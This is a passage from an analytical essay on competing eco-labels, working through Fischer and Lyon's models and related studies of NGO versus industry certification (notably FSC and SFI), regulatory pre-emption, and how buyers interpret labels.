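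A group of firms earns the most from a standard set at half the level that would eliminate its profit. Here that is 0.4 for the low-cost firms and 0.067 for the high-cost firms. An association with two tiers and no rival sets the upper standard at 0.4 but reduces the lower one to 0.033, because a weak lower tier keeps up the price of upper-tier products.

Neither sponsor can keep its preferred standards once the other enters. If the NGO sets a standard of 0.667 for low-cost firms, the association draws them away by offering 0.4, which earns them far more. If the association sets a standard of only 0.033 for high-cost firms, the NGO can offer 0.067, which earns them more. Neither sponsor can then win firms away from 0.4 or 0.067, because those standards give each group its highest profit. The table compares the outcomes.

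| Labels on offer | Upper standard | Lower standard | Total improvement | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 0.400 | 0.033 | 0.093 | 0.0333 |
| Both | 0.400 | 0.067 | 0.107 | 0.0320 |
| NGO only | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.187 | 0.0071 |

Adding the industry label to the NGO's cuts total improvement by 43%. Every firm in the example certifies in all three cases, so participation rates would show no difference between them. The NGO still does some good by doubling what the association would have asked of high-cost firms, an effect Fischer and Lyon compare to a minimum quality standard. But both tiers end up at the standards their firms would have chosen, as though each group had its own trade association.

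An NGO acting alone always does at least as well as the NGO and industry sponsors together, because it could have offered the same pair of standards but chose tougher ones. Once firms can choose an industry label instead, the NGO has surprisingly little influence. It can't hold even part of the market to the standards it prefers by offering tiered labels.

The working paper's result probably looks harsher than it should because its proof assumes that all firms of one kind move together. If firms instead chose separately and someone added a third label at 0.5, the keenest buyers would pay 0.10 more for a product with that label than for one at 0.4, while the additional cost to a low-cost firm would be only 0.09. About half the low-cost firms could therefore adopt the label before the extra price fell to 0.09, which would raise total improvement from 0.107 to 0.117. An NGO could thus recover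 a little of the lost improvement by offering finer tiers, but the total would remain far below 0.187.

Descriptions of this model disagree about which labels each sponsor offers because the result changed between versions. An early draft of Fischer and Lyon's *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabels* reported that each sponsor would offer a single label in equilibrium and that the association's would be stricter. The standards are the same as in the later versions (0.4 and 0.067 in the example). By 2016, Fischer and Lyon had added the requirement that an equilibrium survive small mistakes by either sponsor, and only an arrangement in which both offer the same two tiers met it. The 2019 article also has multi-tier labels as the unique equilibrium.

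The finding on new firms changed more. In the early draft, firms kept entering until profits reached zero, so the association had nothing to gain and withdrew, leaving the NGO with one strict label. In 2019, Fischer and Lyon reported that the multi-tier equilibrium holds even when producers can enter.

According to the 2019 article, under certain conditions the standards that the NGO chooses by itself are also the best for society as a whole, and the industry's never are. This answers a possible objection from defenders of industry labels, that the NGO asks for too much and that profits count as well.

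FSC and SFI are both pass-or-fail labels, so the result for tiered labels does not strictly apply to them. The relevant result is the one for pass-or-fail labels, where rivalry can either strengthen or weaken protection. Fischer and Lyon acknowledge that most real labels are pass-or-fail, even though their model predicts tiers under competition. They suggest several reasons: firms' costs may not vary much, several grades may confuse shoppers, tiers are expensive to run, campaigners need a simple message, or the market may still be adjusting.

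### Why the two models disagree about profit

The 2014 model implied that an association earns more with both labels on the market than with its own alone. In the 2016 paper, the association never earns more when pass-or-fail labels compete than it could with a single label of its own. The results differ because of two assumptions.

One assumption concerns prices. In the 2014 model, the NGO's arrival does not lower the price of products with the industry label, but in the later model it can, because the products compete. In the Reverse example, the NGO's offer to high-cost firms brings them no profit, but it gives buyers an alternative and lowers the price low-cost firms receive. Industry profit falls from 0.032 to 0.021.

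The other assumption concerns firms' costs. In the 2014 model, costs vary continuously, so an NGO standard that is only just worthwhile for the firm at the cutoff benefits every firm with lower costs. In the later model, all low-cost firms are alike. In the Normal equilibrium, the NGO can tighten its standard until these firms earn only what they would have earned under the industry label, so its presence does not raise their profits. Real industries are surely somewhere in between.

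Even so, the association still has a reason to launch a label. If an NGO is already in the market, as FSC was in 1994, the industry's own label more than quadruples its profit (compare the bottom two rows of the table).

### What the sponsors could gain by agreeing

Competition between tiered labels also leaves both sponsors worse off than they could be. In the numerical case, if they agreed to set the upper standard at 0.45 and the lower one at 0.05, total improvement would rise from 0.107 to 0.110 and industry profit from 0.0320 to 0.0325. This works because the low-cost firms are at the peak of their profits, where a slightly stricter standard costs them almost nothing, and because relaxing the lower standard raises the upper-tier price. Fischer and Lyon show that both sponsors can always gain from some agreement to tighten the upper standard and relax the lower one.

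High-cost firms lose a little under this agreement, and the NGO would be tempted to win them over by going back to 0.067, so the two sponsors would need a way to hold each other to the agreement. Fischer and Lyon expect something similar in the long run, with business-led schemes gradually converging and companies and NGOs perhaps then negotiating over a single label that they would govern together.

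They see signs of the first stage in clothing, where the Clean Clothes Campaign, an activist NGO, raised concerns about sweatshops in 1989. So many schemes followed that by 2005 the campaign itself complained about their number, and after 2007 the efforts to harmonize them came increasingly from business. A critic of industry labels would prefer a negotiated merger to rivalry, but would still consider it much worse than an NGO label with no rival, because in the example a merger could achieve at most about 0.114 without cutting the industry's profit.

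### Labels and the resistance to laws

So far, the comparison has been between one voluntary label and two, but a voluntary label might also make a compulsory rule less likely. Heyes and Maxwell modeled this possibility in *Private vs. Public Regulation* (2003; journal version 2004). They imagine a World Environmental Organisation, a global regulator of the sort some governments and scholars were then proposing, that could ban trade in any product below a minimum standard. An NGO can offer only a voluntary label. The firms and buyers are much like those in Fischer and Lyon's 2014 model, which borrowed its buyers from this one.

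A rule changes more firms than a label of the same stringency does. A firm that refuses a label can keep selling unlabeled products, but a firm that refuses to follow a rule has to close, so it complies as long as p(s) − θs is positive. The rule therefore makes some firms change that would have preferred not to, and it shuts down others.

Firms fight a rule in proportion to what it would cost them, and the harder they fight, the less likely it is to pass. Heyes and Maxwell define resistance as the industry's profit if the rule fails minus its profit if the rule passes. If an unregulated industry earns 100 and would earn 90 under the rule, its resistance is 10. If an NGO would offer a label should the rule fail, and that label would raise the industry's profit to 105, resistance to the same rule rises to 15. (A voluntary label can't reduce profits in this model, because firms join only if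 it pays.) The label increases resistance by making the rule's defeat more profitable, even if nobody believes that the label makes a law unnecessary.

The regulator knows this and may weaken its proposal to get it through. But the label also makes a failed proposal less harmful, since some firms would improve anyway, and this encourages the regulator to propose a stricter rule. Heyes and Maxwell find that the label could make the proposed rule stricter or weaker, and could raise or lower society's expected welfare.

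Heyes and Maxwell reach a more favorable result if the label can operate alongside the rule. Every product then meets the legal minimum, and the label marks those that go further. Without political resistance, the combination is better for society than either alone. With resistance, they still conclude that the label raises expected welfare, because it improves the outcome whether or not the rule passes and makes the rule more likely to pass by giving firms something to gain under it.

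The third reason is weaker than the other two. Firms resist the rule less if they can keep the label under it than if the rule abolishes the label. But compared with having no label at all, resistance falls only if the label is worth more to firms with the rule than without it, and the opposite seems more likely. In Fischer and Lyon's example with evenly spread costs, the NGO label alone adds about 0.11 to industry profit. It adds only about 0.04 when a compulsory minimum standard of 1 is in force, because firms already earn the easiest part of the premium under the rule. The industry therefore has about 0.07 more to lose from the rule than if the label had never existed. Letting the label and the rule coexist reduces the pre-emption problem in this case but does not remove it.

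The label in this theory belongs to an NGO, but the risk it describes applies to voluntary labels in general and is greater with an industry label. In the evenly spread example, an industry label alone adds 0.20 to profits, nearly twice as much as the NGO's, so firms would fight harder to keep a rule from replacing it. It also brings less improvement, so it is a poorer fallback if the rule is defeated.

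Heyes and Maxwell expect resistance to be strongest in industries far from the final consumer, where stricter standards do little to raise prices. Timber is arguably one of them. But governments failed to agree on a forest convention in 1992, before either FSC or SFI existed, so neither label can have prevented that treaty. Any laws the two labels did pre-empt would have come later and were probably national.

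## The case that two labels protect more than one

Scholars of private regulation, like campaigners and timber companies, disagree about rival standards. *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards* (2018) divides the scholars into pessimists, who expect firms to drift towards the most lenient standard, and optimists, who expect rivals to push each other upwards. But a second label that never tightens its standard still does some good if it reaches firms that a stricter one leaves out.

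### Firms that the strict label leaves out

Lyon's public dispute with a Trellis writer who defended non-NGO labels was largely about these firms. In his reply, the writer imagines a difficult standard that cuts each certified company's impact by 80 units. Only five companies qualify, for a total reduction of 400 units. A rival label then requires half as much, and 20 companies adopt it, for a total of 800. He also argues that large buyers need a wide choice. The US government can require its agencies to buy Energy Star appliances and EPEAT electronics only because so many products carry those labels.

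In this example, each company that switches to the easier label lowers the total by 40 units and each newcomer raises it by 40, so the rival label helps whenever newcomers outnumber switchers. Newcomers are bound to outnumber switchers here because there are 20 places and only five companies that could switch. The example assumes a large pool of uncertified companies. But in Fischer and Lyon's simulation with the bowed premium, where the NGO had already certified most of the industry, three firms switched for every one that joined.

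If the NGO wanted the greatest total improvement, it could have asked for 40 units itself and reached 800 with a single label. The example is therefore as good an argument for a more lenient NGO as for an industry label. A second sponsor becomes necessary if the NGO's supporters won't let it relax its standard, as Bernstein and Cashore expected, or if five companies would keep doing 80 units while 20 others did 40, for a best-case total of 1,200.

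The Trellis writer accepts that an easier label may drive away the greenest companies, but thinks this would do no harm because they would protect the environment anyway. If so, the strict label was responsible for few of their 400 units. If they were protecting the environment for the price premium, some will do less once an easier label pays better.

According to MediaPost's *EcoLabels*, Lyon called for a few labels with clear standards agreed on by NGOs and industry. He also wanted the government or a disinterested body such as Consumer Reports to rate the labels already in use. The Trellis writer also wants NGOs, companies, officials and academics to write standards together. He and the Trellis writer disagree mainly about whether rival labels do good or harm in the meantime.

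The case for an easy label would be much stronger if firms used it as a step towards a strict one. The Trellis writer expects something similar, a label whose standard starts low and rises once companies are involved. Fischer and Lyon's example with evenly spread costs suggests how hard the step might be. If the NGO label is the only one, a mill with a cost of 0.30 does nothing, but it would certify if its cost fell by 15%, to below 0.256. If the industry label is also available, the mill adopts that one, and because it now has a profitable alternative, it moves up to the NGO label only if its cost falls by 39%, to below 0.184. Practice under the easy standard would have to lower the mill's cost enough to make up the difference, though a mill that does nothing presumably wouldn't learn to lower its cost at all.

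Evidence that firms move up from an easier standard to a harder one is thin. Li cites two studies by Rivera and colleagues, from 2004 and 2006, of American ski resorts in the industry's Sustainable Slopes Program, which competed with a scheme run by an NGO coalition. The researchers found no evidence that participating resorts improved their environmental performance over time, as they would if they were preparing for a harder standard.

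### When the industry's label comes first

Industries sometimes offer the first label. Fischer and Lyon mention StarKist's move to dolphin-safe tuna and the pulp and paper industry's "Totally Chlorine Free" mark. They conclude that if an NGO then adds its own label, total improvement must rise, because the NGO enters only if it can reduce the damage.

With evenly spread costs, the NGO's entry raises the total by half, from 0.94 to 1.40. About 8.4% of firms move up from the industry's old standard of 2.16 to the NGO's standard of 9, which adds 0.57. The association relaxes its standard to 1.53, which brings in another 7.4% of firms and adds 0.11. But the 35% of firms that stay with the industry label now do less, which subtracts 0.22.

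So most of the labeled firms do less after the NGO introduces its label, but a twelfth of the industry does enough extra to more than offset the decline. That is a gain only where the total improvement is what matters.

The claim that an NGO's entry can only help also assumes that the NGO foresees that the association will relax its standard and cares only about total improvement. An NGO that wanted publicity, or that expected the industry's standard to stay the same, might enter when it should have stayed out. Fischer and Lyon leave this possibility aside by taking the NGO's funding as given.

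The argument is most useful to campaigners deciding whether to set up a label alongside an industry one. It doesn't help an industry association entering a market that already has an NGO label, as AF&PA did in 1994, because the alternative there is the NGO label alone.

### How a weak standard might tighten

In Fischer and Lyon's simulations, the industry always loosens its standard when it has to compete with an NGO. Many political scientists think competition can instead lead the industry to tighten its standard. In *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) call this ratcheting up.

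The process starts when researchers and campaigners publicly compare the standards and show where the industry's falls short. Large buyers, who don't want to defend a weak label to their own critics, then write purchasing rules listing the labels they will accept. A label they reject is worth little to the firms that carry it, so the industry association has to close the most visible gaps. The NGO can then draw attention to the remaining ones.

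The heads of the two American forestry schemes described this kind of pressure. In JLC's *Certified Lumber Bodies Battle For Identity, Recognition*, SFI's president, Kathy Abusow, said SFI had become independent of its parent association, revised its standard in 2005 and set up chain-of-custody certification. She said it was now telling customers about these changes. Corey Brinkema, who ran FSC in the United States, said SFI was spending heavily to win credibility. The article also cites comparisons of the schemes by Yale and the independent Forest Certification Resource Center.

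The 2014 model does not allow for this because its buyers pay a little more for each increase in stringency. A purchasing rule instead sets a threshold below which a label earns nothing. In the evenly spread example, an association that would otherwise choose a standard of 1.53 might have to raise it to 3 if the big buyers would accept nothing less.

In this example, however, the tighter standard would not raise total improvement. At a standard of 3, participation in the industry label falls from 42% to 31%. Participation in the NGO label falls from 8.4% to 5.3%, because the stricter industry label brings a better price and attracts some of the NGO's firms. Total improvement stays at 1.40, as it must when costs are evenly spread.

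Purchasing rules can also raise the total by making it harder to sell unlabeled wood. If the price of unlabeled wood fell by 0.3, total improvement would rise to 1.70, whether the industry's standard was 1.53 or 3. A stricter standard is therefore not in itself evidence of more protection, although tightening does help by itself in some other industries. In the simulation with the bowed premium, for instance, every firm was already certified and very few were close to giving up certification, so the association could have asked for a little more without losing many of them.

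The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, which brings together companies and NGOs, tightened its rules on deforestation between 2009 and 2018. Jespersen, Grabs and Gallemore (2024) used more than 160 interviews to explain the change in *Ratcheting up Private Standards by Exploiting Coopetition*. In 2009 a working group proposed emission plans that would have limited the clearing of forest and peatland, and growers almost walked out. Four years later the members adopted only soft requirements. In November 2018 they agreed fairly smoothly to ban new planting on peat and to adopt the High Carbon Stock Approach, a method that relies heavily on satellite data to decide what counts as forest.

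In the years between, critics had pushed the leading companies to compete over their reputations. The companies developed stricter practices outside the Roundtable, using contacts they had made there. Members that had invested heavily in the Roundtable then added the new rules to its standard. Jespersen and colleagues call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition" and recommend that campaigners encourage it elsewhere.

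In this case the new rules were stricter than the old standard. That supports adding an ambitious label to a modest one, but it gives little reason to think that a lax newcomer would make a strict label stricter. It is also a single case, which Jespersen and colleagues studied because the reversal was puzzling. Their review of earlier research found rival standards that drove each other to improve, settled into separate niches, stalled for fear of losing members or raced to the bottom. In other cases the strict standard relaxed as the lax one improved, which gives some support to both sides of the argument.

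The optimists do not claim that rivalry alone is enough. Overdevest and Zeitlin (2014), in *Assembling an experimentalist regime*, accept that overlapping schemes may let companies shop around for the easiest one, but look for ways the schemes can interact more productively. Cashore and colleagues stress the role of public policy and urge scholars to judge a strategy partly by whether it might later trigger a race to the top. This advice is sensible, but it can excuse a weak label indefinitely, since its sponsor can always say that stricter rules are still to come.

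### Two labels now and one later

Fischer and Lyon's conjecture that a second label helps while few firms can improve cheaply, and does harm once most can, offers a compromise.

With standards of 9 and 1.53, as in the evenly spread example, each firm that switches costs 7.47 units and each newcomer adds 1.53. Early on, an industry label might draw 4 of 100 firms away from the NGO and bring in 42 idle ones, for a net gain of about 34 units. Years later, when more firms have learned to improve cheaply, it might draw away 15 and bring in 30, for a net loss of about 66. (In the model both sponsors would adjust their standards between the two dates, which would change the figures.)

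Going from two labels to one is difficult. The industry earns more with both, so the association has no reason to close its label when the label begins to do harm. By then the association will also have staff, auditors and certified members who depend on the label. Fischer and Lyon say that protection would improve in such cases if the government could keep industry labels out, but a government may find it harder to remove a label than to keep one from starting.

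Someone would also have to recognize when the labels could merge. Fischer and Lyon say policymakers would need to understand demand, market structure and production methods, and they cite a 2011 assessment by Blackman and Rivera that too little was known about ecolabels to say how industry structure affects them. If firms learn to improve cheaply because a strict standard forces them to, an easier label might also delay when the two could merge.

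### Firms with equal costs, and an industry of two

The benefits and harms in Fischer and Lyon's models come from differences in firms' costs. Li and van 't Veld (2015), in *Green, greener, greenest*, assume instead that all firms have the same cost of making a green product, and find that industry sponsors don't care whether they face competition or how many grades a label has. As Fischer and Lyon explain, firms with identical costs are equally happy with a strict label or a lax one. The industry association only wants at least one standard set at the level that maximizes the size of the green market.

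An association in this position has no reason to resist a strict NGO label or lure firms away from it. Li and van 't Veld conclude that it is "no accident" that environmentalist and industry labels so often compete. Their model explains peaceful coexistence better than forestry, where some owners can meet a strict standard far more cheaply than others and the two camps have been hostile from the start. They also find that environmentalist sponsors should compete with each other only if buyers' preferences are skewed in a particular way, so their results don't support adding more labels in general.

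In Yi Li's model, two identical firms compete on price. They need different products to avoid undercutting each other, so only one improves and the other stays at the legal minimum. Unlike in Fischer and Lyon's model, the industry label cannot bring in a firm that would otherwise do nothing, so it never raises total improvement. At best, it leaves the total unchanged, as it does when quality adds enough to the cost of each unit.

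For example, suppose buyers' tastes for quality are spread evenly between 1 and 2. If a unit of quality adds 2 to the cost of a product, total improvement is 0.04 with or without the industry label. If it adds only 1, total improvement falls from 0.30 under the NGO label alone to 0.19 when the two labels compete. The NGO alone would set a standard so strict that the labeled firm earned no profit, but the industry prefers a weaker one.

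Firms and buyers together gain about 0.05 from the weaker standard. In this example, competition therefore makes society better off only if society values a unit of improvement at less than 0.42, in the same units as profit. Li recommends promoting competition where the government gives private benefits a relatively high weight. This is a respectable argument for industry labels, but it rests on private benefits rather than protection.

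Li also argues that an industry may enter with the stricter label if the NGO's standard is low. Li's possible example is the Alaska salmon industry, which left the NGO-sponsored Marine Stewardship Council and started its own label because it was concerned that the council's standard had weakened. But an industry that leaves an NGO scheme has an interest in calling that scheme too weak.

### Cost, small owners and monopoly

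Defenders of industry schemes in forestry tend to worry more about what a single strict sponsor could do to landowners than about total improvement. A *Forbes* column, summarized by the trade news site Timberbiz, argues that owners have different values and constraints, so they should be able to choose among FSC, SFI and the American Tree Farm System. It argues that if FSC had a monopoly, it would impose its rules before anyone had properly counted their costs, and that rival schemes can correct mistakes faster because owners and buyers can leave.

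This matters particularly for small owners. An auditor's visit costs about the same whether the forest covers 50 acres or 5,000, so a family with one woodlot pays far more per tree than a timber company. A scheme with simpler requirements may be the only one such a family can afford. But FSC could also meet this need by simplifying its rules for small forests, so the need does not necessarily justify a weaker standard for large companies.

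The column relies on estimates by Brooks Mendell and Amanda Hamsley Lang, who found that FSC allows owners to harvest less timber from the same land than the other two schemes. They calculated that applying FSC across Oregon could eliminate more than 31,000 jobs, including those in supporting businesses, and over $6 million a year in severance taxes, which states charge on harvested timber. In Arkansas, the corresponding losses under FSC's plantation standard could be up to 10,000 jobs and more than $600,000. According to the column, if Americans cut less timber, countries with weaker rules may cut more, which could increase damage to forests worldwide.

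These figures describe what would happen if every owner in a state had to follow FSC's rules. A voluntary label does not have that effect, even when it is the only one. Owners who found FSC too expensive could go without a certificate and keep harvesting as before, and no jobs would be lost. The estimates matter only if large buyers refuse uncertified wood, which would make the label close to compulsory. In that case the objection about foreign timber is serious, and a second label that let more owners sell to those buyers would be worth more than the simple models suggest.

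Timberbiz attributes the study to EconoSTATS but does not say who paid for it. This is a significant omission because timber companies would benefit from the conclusion. Fischer and Lyon disclose that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Mistra Foundation supported their research. A sponsor's interest is a good reason to check the EconoSTATS study's assumption that every owner would have to comply, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

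Another defense is that the schemes hardly differ in practice. Jim Bowyer, an emeritus professor at the University of Minnesota, told JLC that FSC, SFI and the others were "remarkably the same" on the ground. Brinkema replied that they could not be further apart. If Bowyer is right, forests lose little when an owner switches to SFI, but then FSC can't also be depriving Oregon of 31,000 jobs. The timber losses that Mendell and Lang attribute to FSC would mean that SFI lets owners cut a good deal that FSC would leave standing.

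## Whether buyers can tell a strict label from a weak one

Experts like Bowyer and Brinkema disagree about how much FSC and SFI differ, so a shopper looking at two small logos is unlikely to be able to tell. Fischer and Lyon set this difficulty aside by assuming "error-free labels".

Buyers often don't know what a label requires. *But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) cites a Dutch study that tested how well consumers understood the labels they recognized. Depending on the label, between 9% and 91% had at least an adequate understanding. Some labels are barely known. In a survey from the late 1990s, fewer than 2% of Swedes could name the European Union's Flower label without prompting.

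### Buyers who think all labels are alike

Heyes and colleagues describe two models by the economist Brécard in which buyers can tell competing labels apart but assume that their standards are equally strict. In Fischer and Lyon's example with evenly spread costs, the NGO's standard is 9 units and the industry's is 1.53, and buyers who read the labels correctly pay premiums of 2.30 and 0.93 respectively. If buyers instead assumed that both labels required about 5 units, they would pay 1.79 for either.

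No firm would then choose the NGO label, which costs nearly six times as much to meet and earns nothing extra. But the industry label now pays so well that every firm adopts it. Total improvement is 1.53, slightly more than the 1.40 expected with well-informed buyers.

So confusion can help the environment if buyers think well enough of labels in general, which in this example means assuming that each label requires at least 3.7 units. If they assume that every label requires only 1.53, about half the firms certify and the total drops to 0.78.

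The gain is unlikely to last, because the price no longer depends on what the association requires. The association can therefore cut its standard, which saves its members money without lowering the price they receive. At a standard of 0.5, every firm would still certify, but the total would be only 0.5. The NGO could win firms back only by setting an even lower standard. The strict label does much worse here than under the honest competition in Fischer and Lyon's model, where the NGO keeps the firms with the lowest costs.

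### Buyers who guess how strict a label is

A more careful buyer might judge the label itself. If a big off-road vehicle carries a low-emission label, either the vehicle is cleaner than it looks or the label is easy to get. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) models buyers who reason this way.

In the model, a firm's quality and the label's standard are both fixed numbers between 0 and 1. The firm knows both, while buyers know only how likely each value is. A firm that meets the standard can pay a fee to carry the label, and firms earn more when buyers think their quality is higher. Since quality is fixed, the model covers what buyers learn from labels but not how much firms improve.

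Suppose all values of quality and of the standard are equally likely. Before seeing a label, a buyer's best guess for each is 1/2. A label shows that the product's quality is above the standard, so the buyer raises the estimate of quality to 2/3 and lowers the estimate of the standard to 1/3. Without a label, the estimate of quality falls to 1/3.

If buyers knew the standard, these estimates of quality would average 3/4 with a label and 1/4 without one. The label would then be worth 1/2 to a firm, compared with 1/3 when buyers have to guess. At a fee of 0.4, certifying can therefore be profitable only if buyers know the standard.

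Harbaugh and colleagues call buyers' lower opinion of a standard after a firm meets it the "Groucho effect", after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him. The effect is strongest for firms with bad reputations. For a firm from an industry whose quality averages 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, with high values rare (a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 9), a label with a known standard would raise buyers' estimate of the firm's quality to 0.55 on average. If buyers have to guess the standard, their estimate rises only to 0.18, because they conclude that a label such a firm can get must be easy to get and lower their estimate of the standard from 0.5 to 0.09.

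This is awkward for a trade association that creates a label in response to campaigners' attacks on its members. The members that meet a demanding standard would gain the most if buyers knew how demanding it is.

With several labels, a buyer who can't tell which is the strictest can conclude only that a labeled firm met the easiest standard. The table extends the example with equally likely values to more labels, assuming that every firm that can get a label gets one. The last column shows how much the labels reduce the average squared error of buyers' estimates. A single label with a known standard would reduce it by 50%.

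| Number of labels | Firms that can get one | Estimated quality with a label | Estimated quality without | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.63 | 0.25 | 38% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.17 | 33% |
| 30 | 97% | 0.52 | 0.03 | 9% |

Harbaugh and colleagues found more than 30 labels for forest products in an online directory. In their example with that many labels, nearly every firm pays for one just to avoid looking like the worst, and buyers learn very little. The researchers also prove that as the number of labels of uncertain strictness grows, what buyers learn from them approaches nothing.

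But the table shows that buyers learn slightly more from two labels than from one, so the loss need not start with the second label. Although carrying a label is less impressive when there are two, the lack of one counts more heavily against a product. The model is therefore a better argument against having many labels than against having a single rival to the NGO's.

Buyers also have to guess why a product has no label. No major laundry detergent carried the EU Flower, which could have meant that the standard was very strict or that no manufacturer had bothered to seek it. Harbaugh and colleagues think it was the second. Where buyers don't expect a label, its absence does a firm little harm, so even firms that qualify may skip it to save the fee.

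In principle, buyers could infer how strict a label is from the firms that carry it. For example, AF&PA required all its members to follow SFI's principles, so buyers could have inferred that every member was able to meet them. But firms have reasons to undermine this inference. If a respected company adopts a label, disreputable ones want the same label because buyers will assume it is strict. The respected company would then prefer a different label, even an easier one, to avoid the association. This explains why new schemes try to recruit respected companies first.

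Harbaugh and colleagues suggest focusing on one label that buyers expect every qualifying firm to carry. A product with a different label then looks as if it failed to qualify for the expected one, even if buyers remain unsure how strict that label is. NGOs therefore have a reason to accept a less demanding standard if it is more likely to become the expected label. Harbaugh and colleagues think an industry label could also fill this role. Buyers would learn more, but the model can't be used to predict whether forests would benefit, because it holds quality fixed.

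### Judging by price

Buyers who can't interpret the labels may assume that the more expensive product is greener. Ben Youssef and Abderrazak (2011), in *Multiplicity of Eco-Labels, Competition, and the Environment*, find that a second label raises the environmental quality of labeled goods in a market where buyers know each product's true quality, but raises prices and lowers quality in one where buyers infer quality from price.

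In the usual account of price signals, a high price is convincing evidence of quality only if the maker of a worse product would earn less by charging it too. Suppose a plank costs $2 to make to a weak standard and $4 to make to a strict one, and the weak standard's maker earns $200 a week when pricing honestly. If buyers understood the labels, the strict maker would do best at $7, selling 60 planks a week and earning $180.

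If buyers can't tell the labels apart, the weak maker could also charge $7, pass for the strict one and earn $300, so buyers can't infer from a $7 price that a label is strict. If each extra dollar on the price loses 20 sales, the strict maker sells only 30 planks at $8.50. Imitating that price would earn the weak maker $195, less than the $200 it earns from honest pricing, so buyers can take $8.50 as a sign of the strict label. But they pay more, and the strict maker's earnings fall to $135, which gives firms less reason to produce the better plank.

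For this to work, buyers have to agree that a higher price means a greener product. Ansink and Klapwijk (2026), in *Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels*, offer some evidence that buyers don't agree. The researchers surveyed 619 Americans online in July 2020. Some respondents saw trash bags with a red or green environmental label, and others saw bags with a red, yellow or green one. The researchers then asked them which of two bags that differed only in price was better for the environment.

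Among people who had seen the two-color label, 23.5% chose the more expensive bag, 19.3% chose the cheaper one and the rest thought the two were equal. Among those who had seen three colors, 19.0% chose the more expensive bag and 8.8% the cheaper one. The more detailed label made people less inclined to judge by price. But even with the two-color label, almost as many people chose the cheaper bag as the more expensive one, so a firm that raised its price to look greener would have convinced few of them. The respondents weren't spending their own money, and people probably don't associate trash bags with expensive green brands.

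Ansink and Klapwijk also point out a risk in adding grades, as LEED does and as Fischer and Lyon's multi-tier sponsors do. If two products score 0.18 and 0.22 for greenness and a new cutoff at 0.20 puts them in different grades, buyers may pay more for the higher-scoring one than the small difference is worth to them. In the experiment, adding the middle color made respondents more likely to choose products with the top grade.

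### Choosing a certifier that buyers will believe

A firm chooses a label with buyers' likely reaction in mind. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) study a seller who can choose among certifiers, some friendlier to sellers than others. The certifier examines the product and either endorses it, perhaps after demanding changes, or refuses. Users then decide whether to adopt the product. A tough certifier is more likely to refuse, but its endorsement does more to persuade users.

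For example, suppose a product has a known appeal plus a hidden quality that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and users adopt it if they expect the total to be at least 70. The seller doesn't know the hidden quality either. If a certifier endorses only products with a hidden quality above 20, users expect an endorsed product to have a hidden quality of 60 on average. A seller whose product has a known appeal of 10 can therefore use this certifier, and the product has an 80% chance of passing. If the known appeal is 0, the seller needs a certifier with a cutoff of 40, which raises the expected hidden quality to 70 but lowers the chance of passing to 60%. If the known appeal is 20, a certifier that endorses every product is enough.

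So the seller picks the most lenient certifier that still persuades users, and sellers with less appealing products need stricter ones. A seller can also make up for low appeal with concessions, such as a lower price. In the example, a concession worth 10 would let the seller with no known appeal use the more lenient certifier. Lerner and Tirole find that sellers with more appealing products choose more lenient certifiers and concede less. They also find that a seller with too few certifiers to choose from has to concede more than it would like.

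The model implies that timber companies with poor reputations should want a strict, independent certifier, because a lenient one would convince nobody. SFI's move from self-reporting to outside audits fits this, although pressure from campaigners and large customers could explain it just as well.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, a strict label can help a distrusted firm because users know how friendly each certifier is to firms. The Groucho effect, where buyers lack this knowledge, implies that companies with poor reputations get little out of any label. If buyers can't recognize strictness, a distrusted firm may as well choose the cheapest label.

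### What the sponsor's name reveals

Buyers might not need to know the exact standards if they knew which label was stricter. In the example with two labels and equally likely values, buyers who know only the ranking would estimate a quality of 0.75 for a product with the stricter label, 0.50 for one with only the weaker label and 0.25 for one with neither. This removes half of the average squared error, as much as a single label whose exact standard they know. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that buyers could infer the ranking from who sponsors each label, by assuming that an NGO's label is harder to earn than an industry's.

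Buyers who expect industry-sponsored labels to have weaker rules would be right on average. In *Regulation and Governance*, Darnell, Ji and Potoski examined the rules of 189 prominent eco-labels on environmental performance, monitoring and conformance. Most labels had at least basic rules in these areas. Labels with independent sponsors had the strongest rules, followed by government labels and then industry labels. Industry labels also scored below the rest among the 51 agricultural labels in *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods*. That paper treats a scheme's engagement with stakeholders as a further influence on its rules, so the sponsor is only part of the evidence of how strict a label is.

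Both studies grade labels on their written requirements, which are also what buyers in the theoretical models try to guess. But the studies report averages, and a shopper wants to compare two particular labels. If the Alaska salmon industry was right that its own label was stricter, the rule of thumb would mislead a shopper.

Packages often don't make clear who is behind a label. Harbaugh and colleagues give the example of FSC and SFI, which have similar-looking marks but very different backers. Of the 363 schemes in the directory they used, NGOs ran 209, industry groups 59, governments 53 and for-profit firms 42. Sponsors can also change. SFI's president stressed its independence from its parent association, and the more buyers rely on the sponsor's name, the more reason an industry has to distance itself from its label.

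Consumers seem to care who sponsors a label when they know who it is. A survey of 1,278 internet users in the UK asked how much they trusted government, environmental NGOs and companies to inform them about climate change, and whether labels affected what they bought. Each additional point of trust in NGOs, on a five-point scale, was associated with 18% higher odds of saying that labels affected their purchases. The association was similar for trust in government, but greater trust in companies was associated with lower odds.

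The researchers also showed survey respondents five labels and asked whether each would influence their choices. The researchers classed two as business-sponsored: the Soil Association's organic label, which requires third-party certification, and the Mobius Loop recycling symbol, which doesn't. People who distrusted companies were more inclined to use the organic label but no more inclined to use the Mobius Loop. The researchers took this as a sign that outside certification can win over people who distrust a business sponsor.

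Two labels are thin evidence for that conclusion. The Soil Association is a charity, so it is an odd stand-in for a trade association, and an organic label differs from a recycling symbol in many ways besides its auditing. People who distrusted companies were also more inclined to use the EU's energy label, which had no third-party certification, by the same margin as the organic one. Perhaps they pay more attention to environmental labels in general.

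If outside audits win buyers' trust, they can help a weak label as much as a strict one. A buyer who takes an honest audit as proof of a strict standard makes the same mistake as the buyers in Brécard's models.

### Shoppers and professional buyers

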